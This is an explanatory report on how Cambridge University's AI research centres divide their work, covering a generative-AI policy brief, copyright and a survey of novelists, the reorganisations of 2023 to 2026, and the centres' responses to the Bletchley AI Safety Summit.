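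Alongside the Bill they proposed several uses of public money and tax policy:

- tax credits for any business that applied generative AI to its operations or developed products with it
- a more generous Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme, which gives tax relief to people who invest in very young companies
- larger subsidies for expensive or strategically important work, such as chips and cyber defence
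- prizes for good uses of AI that employees had discovered for themselves
- lobbying of the cloud companies to put GPU clusters in Britain, so that bodies such as the NHS could use AI without sending sensitive data abroad

They did not settle the major choice between a nationalist policy, which would favour British suppliers and challenge foreign takeovers, and an open one, which would attract foreign founders with visas and low taxes. The two are hard to combine, because founders may stay away from a country that could stop them selling their companies.

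### How well the argument holds up

The argument about trust is weaker than the one about legal certainty. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users at record speed without any AI law, and Glenster and Gilbert themselves reported that remote workers were using it in secret. Individuals evidently didn't need legislation before trying it. Large organisations had better reason to wait for clear rules, because they worry about data protection and lawsuits.

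Glenster and Gilbert at one point expected a few dominant model providers to emerge and raise their prices, but elsewhere they thought competition might push prices down. If the first forecast is right, a country that only builds applications will have to pay whatever the providers charge. They answered that application developers can easily switch models, but switching helps only if competing providers remain.

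Some firms would claim the tax credits for AI tools they would have bought anyway, and almost any business could relabel an office subscription as AI investment. Glenster and Gilbert did not estimate the cost of the credits. They conceded that fifteen years of digital innovation had made no discernible difference to measured British productivity, which is a reason to try the credits on a small scale first.

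Events have supported much of their view on foundation models. The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, so Britain had the talent, but an American company owns the laboratory. The shortage of chips eased sooner than the brief implied. Microsoft promised in November 2023 to bring more than 20,000 advanced GPUs to Britain, and Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, became fully operational in July 2025.

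The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 backed wider adoption, much as Glenster and Gilbert had, but it also recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to secure a British stake in the most advanced systems. Britain stayed open to foreign takeovers. In July 2024 SoftBank of Japan bought Graphcore, the British chip designer that Glenster and Gilbert had used as an example of a supplier the state might favour.

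Their AI Bill made less progress. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, a much narrower aim than a law on how every sector uses AI. The government had not introduced even this narrower legislation by the end of 2025.

The Minderoo Centre and the Trades Union Congress convened a committee, co-chaired by Neff, to advise lawyers drafting a bill on AI in the workplace. The centre supplied the secretariat, and the draft came out in spring 2024, according to the centre's annual report and news page. The draft was a campaigning document without the force of law.

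### Conferences, a podcast and the other AI centres

The links between the two bodies were lighter in 2024. Neff spoke on disruption at the Bennett Institute's annual conference. By May the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy was also promoting a podcast episode on whether governments can regulate AI without stifling innovation. The episode was part of *Crossing Channels*, which the Bennett Institute makes with the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse.

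There is little sign of similar work with CFI or CSER. Neither centre is a named partner in the two joint briefs. The clearest connection is the 2024 paper on computing power that Coyle co-wrote with researchers from CSER and CFI, which involved the Bennett Institute but not the Minderoo Centre. Informal contact was probably more common, since these people worked on related subjects at the same university.

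### Copyright and the creative industries

The second joint brief dealt with developers' practice of training AI models on huge numbers of books, pictures and recordings, often without asking the owners. The first brief had only touched on this problem. The government proposed to let developers continue unless the owner of a work opted out.

*AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* (Glenster, Hampton and colleagues, 2025) advised against a copyright exemption that would let AI companies train on creative works unless the creators opted out. Lucy Hampton was at the Bennett Institute, and the other three authors, including Neff, were at the Minderoo Centre. Copyright normally protects a work automatically, but under an opt-out the creator has to act to keep that protection. Few writers or illustrators know everywhere their work appears online, and nobody had explained how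 a company would remove work it had already used. The authors favoured paid licences and a legal duty to disclose training data, and they wanted the government to make a proper economic case before creating any exemption.

Coyle argued in the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Government’s proposed ‘opt-out’ model for training AI* (2025) that the existing legal uncertainty hurt both creators, who went unpaid, and AI companies, which hesitated to invest. The 2023 brief had also presented clear law as good for business.

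Some of the evidence was thin. Glenster and colleagues compared the £124.6 billion that the creative industries add to the economy with £3.7 billion from AI companies. The real contrast is smaller, because the official definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, while the AI figure leaves out the many firms that only use AI. Glenster and colleagues also acknowledged a lack of data on how AI was affecting creative firms' productivity. This was a fair reason to ask for more research, but without that data they couldn't measure the damage from an opt-out any better than the government could measure the benefit.

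A harder objection is that British law may not apply to the training. Stability AI, which Glenster and Gilbert had profiled in 2023, trained its image models in the United States. Getty Images sued it in London but had to drop its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain, and in November 2025 it lost most of its remaining claims. A stricter British rule might encourage companies to train abroad, unless it also covered the models they sell in Britain.

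The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish an economic assessment of its copyright options. This was close to what Glenster and colleagues had asked for, although many others had campaigned for it too.

### What novelists reported

The Minderoo Centre collected some of the missing evidence itself. Clementine Collett, a research fellow there, surveyed 332 people in British fiction between February and May 2025: 258 published novelists, 32 literary agents and 42 people who worked in publishing. Collett also ran interviews, focus groups and a forum in Cambridge. BRAID UK, a programme of the Arts and Humanities Research Council, funded the work. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, co-published the resulting report, which the Minderoo Centre, then at CRASSH, launched at a webinar on 20 November 2025.

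Just over half of the novelists (51%) thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. AI had already reduced the income of 39%, they said, and 85% expected it to do so in future. Part of the loss came from copywriting and translation, which many novelists live on and which were becoming scarcer. Some had found books on Amazon under their names that they hadn't written. Respondents thought romance writers were the most exposed, followed by writers of thrillers and crime.

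Four in five respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third of the novelists used it, mainly to look things up. But 97% felt "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

These figures are based on what novelists believe and report, which is weaker evidence than sales data or tax returns. Writers who were worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond. The 39% is therefore a better guide to how widespread the complaint is than to how much money authors have lost. Novelists who fear being replaced may also be wrong about what readers will buy.

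The survey is more persuasive on copyright, where the question is what novelists want. Of all respondents, 86% preferred an opt-in system, in which developers ask permission first and pay. Among the novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely use an opt-out if the government went ahead with one. Nearly half wanted a writers' union or society to handle licences for them, which would spare each author from negotiating with technology companies alone.

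Collett's *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) addressed copyright and also recommended that schools teach creative writing without AI. In January 2026, writers, publishers, lawyers and parliamentarians discussed the findings at a policy roundtable, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026).

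## Who studies what in AI after the reorganisations of 2023 to 2026

The Minderoo Centre was still part of CRASSH in November 2025, when Collett published the survey of novelists. It left in July 2026. By then, two other reorganisations had changed where many of Cambridge's AI researchers work.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

CFI and CSER had worked closely since 2016. On 21 November 2023 the university brought them together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), whose researchers build AI systems, in the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH). One of CHIA's doctoral students, Aleesha Hamid, was improving "eye typing", which lets people with severe motor disabilities write by moving their eyes. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director, wanted language technology to cover at least a thousand more languages.

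Stephen Cave became ITH's director and used history to argue for it. Earlier technologies had made people richer and more numerous, but Cave blamed the last industrial revolution for greenhouse gases and for helping fascism and communism to rise. Cave argued that avoiding a repeat would take historians and philosophers as well as engineers. Korhonen had a more practical reason, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Scientists and engineers had done most of the work of developing AI, and Korhonen wanted people from the humanities and social sciences to influence it earlier.

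The centres described the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) a little differently. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) said the mission was to "integrate rather than separate" the insights of different disciplines. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI called ITH a "useful umbrella structure" for centres that would continue their own work and collaborate when they saw an opportunity. The second description seems more accurate, because each centre has kept its name and remit, and ITH's *Our Research* still divides the institute's work among the three centres.

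### The Bennett School

In October 2025 the Bennett Institute became a university department, the Bennett School of Public Policy, again with money from the Peter Bennett Foundation. Its co-directors, Coyle and Kenny, wanted to end the habit of treating each problem as a matter for one field, such as education or economics, and to bring research and teaching together. The School took over an existing master's degree in public policy from the politics department, and Kenny hoped for a "creative and innovative dialogue" between researchers and students (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025).

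When the university announced the Bennett School of Public Policy in March 2025, Kenny described the Bennett Institute as the School's research engine, which suggested that the institute would survive inside it. But the School now describes itself as the institute's replacement.

AI was one of the School's priorities from the start. Coyle and colleagues were studying how businesses in fields from car engineering to special effects use Unreal, a software engine made for video games. Coyle wanted to know why firms struggle to adopt a tool even when it lets them immediately do on screen work that used to take several days and an outside contractor. The School had also produced a toolkit to help civil servants use large language models, according to the University of Cambridge's *Major new policy school at Cambridge set to advance ‘good growth’* (2025).

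Coyle designed a second master's degree, in digital policy, which the School scheduled for October 2026. Its planned teachers included economists, political scientists and machine learning engineers. Coyle thought the United States and China were far ahead on AI, so Britain and the European Union should find their own strengths and train policymakers who understand data. The 2023 brief on generative AI, whose foreword Coyle had signed, gave similar advice.

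The School's AI and Geopolitics Project deals with relations between countries. Its director, Verity Harding, was once global head of policy at DeepMind. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, the project examines common stories about AI and world politics and looks for chances to cooperate across borders. In June 2026 it published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays against the idea that AI is a zero-sum arms race between America and China, in which one country's gain is the other's loss. Coyle contributed to the collection. Her earlier remark that the two countries are "way ahead" is compatible with its position, since one country can be ahead of another without either having to lose.

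### The Minderoo Centre leaves CRASSH

The Minderoo Centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL) on 20 July 2026, with a new gift of £3 million over three years from the Minderoo Foundation. CISL, which has a worldwide network of business leaders and policymakers, argued that businesses needed trusted guidance on AI and that the Minderoo Centre could supply the research behind it (CISL, 2026). Neff welcomed "another avenue for us to translate research into impact".

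None of this explains why the centre left CRASSH, and CISL gave no reason in its announcement. Money may have influenced the timing. The foundation's original gift covered five years from 2020, so the centre needed a new one around the time it moved, and a funder renewing a grant may well ask who will use the research.

The new home is a slightly odd match for the centre's politics. In June 2026, *Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy*, its entry in the national directory Mapping the Arts and Humanities, still described technology companies' "uncontrolled accumulation of power" as a major threat to democracy. The centre might find it harder to speak freely inside an institute that depends on good relations with business. But most companies buy AI rather than sell it, and have their own reasons to want suppliers they can hold to account. It also helps that the £3 million comes from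 a foundation, not CISL's corporate contacts. CISL promised new projects on "sustainable AI economies" but gave no details, so it is too early to tell whether the centre's research will change.

### What CRASSH still hosts

CRASSH lost its main project on AI, but it is still linked to the subject through Cambridge Digital Humanities (CDH), a centre that studies the cultural effects of digital technology and uses computers in humanities research. The same directory, Mapping the Arts and Humanities, lists CRASSH as CDH's parent body. CDH's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, a job advertisement under CRASSH's name, offered a three-year post from spring 2026 on AI and the future of creativity. The researcher would work with Caroline Bassett, CDH's director, on what authorship and originality mean when people and machines make something together. Collett had asked novelists about their income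 and rights. CDH's question comes before those, because a court or publisher has to decide who the author of a work is before the author can be paid.

CRASSH and ITH both belong to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities. A School is a group of faculties and centres under common academic and financial planning. The School's undated organisation chart lists both, along with CDH, CFI, CSER and CHIA. CRASSH also serves social scientists, but their School, the Humanities and Social Sciences, only "maintains links" with it, according to that School's *Institutions in the School*. CSER is now in the same School as CRASSH, its former host, but they no longer have the same address.

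The University of Cambridge groups CDH with ITH's three centres in a research programme on digital technology, according to its *Humanising Our Digital Futures*. CRASSH has no part of its own in that programme, so its present role in AI research consists mostly of CDH's work.

### The division of work in late 2026

The five main bodies have different specialities, at least on paper.

| Body | Main interest in AI | Recent example |
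|---|---|---|
| CSER | Extreme risks | Joint programme with CFI; its listed grants are on disease and heat |
| CFI | The nature and ethics of AI | Cambridge Digital Minds, launched by May 2026 |
| Bennett School | Business adoption, government use and geopolitics | Essays on the "arms race", June 2026 |
| Minderoo Centre | Corporate power and accountability | Survey of novelists, November 2025 |
| Engineering | Machine learning methods | Aardvark Weather, March 2025 |

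Cambridge Digital Minds fits CFI's remit well. Its leader, Lucius Caviola, works on the social science of AI and describes the project as preparing society for AI systems so advanced that they may have real minds. It brings together philosophers, social scientists, AI researchers and policymakers, and Caviola wants to "build the field now", according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Cambridge Digital Minds*.

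Richard Turner, in Engineering, led the development of a machine learning model that forecasts the weather. In conventional forecasting, a supercomputer first combines observations into an estimate of the current atmosphere, then uses the equations of physics to calculate what will happen next. The model, described in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Turner and colleagues, 2025), replaces both stages and produces a forecast directly from observations. It can run on a desktop computer, and it beat the American national forecasting system on many measures while using about a tenth of the usual data. Anna Allen, the paper's first author, was in Computer Science.

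CSER's current role in AI research is the hardest to determine. It still names AI as one of its main subjects, together with biological and environmental risks. But the two CSER grants in the University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS* are Charlotte Hammer's on outbreaks of infectious disease and Constantin Arnscheidt's, funded by the Minderoo Foundation, on the chain of disasters that lethal humidity might set off. The university calls the list a sample, so CSER may well have AI grants that aren't on it.

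CSER appears to do much of its AI work jointly with CFI. The two centres set up a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility to study how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society" and what policies could reduce the danger. That sounds like CSER's subject, but the programme's director in 2023 was Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's former manager, who by then gave CFI as an affiliation. Anyone looking for Cambridge's research on extreme risks from AI would need to check both centres.

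Other boundaries are just as loose:

- CHIA develops AI within an institute that belongs to Arts and Humanities, so Engineering has no monopoly on technical work.
- Audrey Borowski holds a grant under CDH for a study of algorithms and ideology, and the Centre for Science and Policy lists Borowski as a fellow at CFI.
- The Bennett School studies AI in government, but ai@cam ran six projects with local government in 2025–26, according to ai@cam's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).
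- Only one Cambridge researcher joined the writing group of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from more than 30 countries. That was a doctoral student in Modern and Medieval Languages and Linguistics, as MMLL, the student's faculty, announced.

The table is a reasonable guide to each body's main interests, but it is much less useful for predicting who is working on a particular question.

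### Near-term and long-term concerns

Researchers have often divided the subject into near-term and long-term concerns. Some study harms from systems already in use, such as bias and the loss of privacy, while others worry about what far more capable systems might do. The first group can see the second group's concerns as a distraction that suits technology companies, since a firm may prefer discussing a hypothetical catastrophe to answering for a biased product. The second group replies that a catastrophe would be far worse than any present harm and that people must prepare for it in advance.

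Two short papers by people at Cambridge and Oxford propose different ways to get past this divide. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake and thought the two camps had more to learn from each other than they admitted. Methods for making today's systems reliable and understandable may also help with more capable ones, and the rules and institutions that governments set up now will affect how well they can respond later.

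Carina Prunkl of Oxford and Jess Whittlestone of CFI had a more basic complaint. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), they argued that the two labels run together four separate choices:

- Capabilities: does the research concern existing AI or much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: does it look at immediate effects or ones far in the future?
- Certainty: are those effects fairly well understood or speculative?
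- Extremity: does it consider harms of every size or concentrate on the very largest?

A government can already use face recognition to find and arrest its critics, which does immediate harm. The same system could also help keep a dictatorship in power for fifty years, an effect that is distant, uncertain and extreme. Calling this problem "near-term" or "long-term" therefore gives a reader almost no idea what a researcher plans to study.

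Prunkl and Whittlestone's account holds up better, partly because distinctions based on dates become outdated. In 2023 Ó hÉigeartaigh described AI's help with large cyberattacks as something experts feared from future models, but it is a problem now. Their scheme also explains CSER's place in Cambridge quite well, since CSER chooses subjects for how extreme they are. It works less well for the Minderoo Centre, because none of the four choices covers the centre's main question of who holds power over a technology.

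### Should the work be separate?

There are decent reasons to keep several bodies. A centre with its own staff can keep working on extreme risks when other topics seem more pressing. Research on corporate power might suffer if its authors shared a budget with colleagues who needed a technology company's money or computers. Specialised centres are also easier for funders to find. The day after ITH's launch, the government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks, and CSER treated the news as support for its field.

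The drawback is that different groups may study the same problem under different names. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the arms race metaphor in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), long before the Bennett School's essays on it. They warned that talk of a race could help start one and tempt developers to neglect safety. Geopolitics and extreme risk are hard to separate here, because a government that believes it is in a race has less reason to wait for safety tests.

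Concentrated power is another shared problem. The Minderoo Centre worries that a few companies control the technology everyone else depends on. Someone at CSER might worry that whoever controls a very powerful system could do irreversible damage with it. Both would want to know who owns the computers, who can inspect the models and who can order a company to stop.

The bodies can work together without merging. The 2024 paper on computing power had authors from three of them and required no reorganisation of the university. Separate bodies make sense for protecting money and independence, but they divide research problems poorly, so it matters a good deal whether their researchers keep writing papers together.

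### Cambridge and the Bletchley summit

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 made the dispute public. The British government focused the summit on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reported that rights groups and labour organisations held their own events and warned that predictions of doom could overshadow existing harms.

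The Minderoo Centre worked mainly through the AI Fringe, a programme of talks from 30 October to 3 November, with its main events at the British Library. The talks covered work, law, democracy and climate, among other themes. AIhub (2023), a news site about AI research, described the programme as completely independent of the summit but intended to complement it. The organisers wanted to include communities that such discussions had often left out.

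Neff spoke there on a panel about developing and deploying AI, and objected to the lack of civil society groups and of issues from the Global South at Bletchley. Neff argued that when a technology enters an industry, its developers should talk to the people who do the work. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, Neff also wanted better British law and closer monitoring of how AI systems affect people in practice, and warned against ceding too much power to a handful of American companies. In *AI Safety Summit Diary*, Neff (2023) described giving an interview to Swedish television and preparing for the BBC's *Woman's Hour* that week, so the centre was also trying to reach people who don't attend policy events.

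Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading researcher on extreme risk, was more positive about the summit. In *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the agreement by twenty-eight governments that the risks of frontier AI needed attention as much-needed progress, but only a first step. The article also warned that extreme risks "must not distract from existing challenges", including bias, hate speech and false information during elections. Many of the summit's critics gave the same warning in stronger terms. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk shared the article as its own news.

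The Bennett Institute's contribution was about international politics. On the summit's opening day, ai@cam's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023) included an interview with Harding, whose project examined the subject in terms of democracy and human rights. The Department of Engineering does not seem to have taken a public position, which is normal for a department whose members speak as individuals.

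Neil Lawrence, the machine learning professor, criticised the summit more sharply than either centre did. He joined more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations in signing an open letter that called it a "missed opportunity" and criticised its focus on speculative future risks, the exclusion of workers and the dominance of big technology firms, as Computer Weekly reported. Lawrence is one of the university's best-known technical experts, and he sided with the people most worried about present harms, so the university's AI researchers don't divide neatly into engineers and critics.

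After the summit Neff, one of the critics, went to a small dinner where people from both Bletchley and the Fringe discussed what to do next. Google DeepMind's head of policy and a partner at Radical Ventures, an investment firm, organised the dinner.
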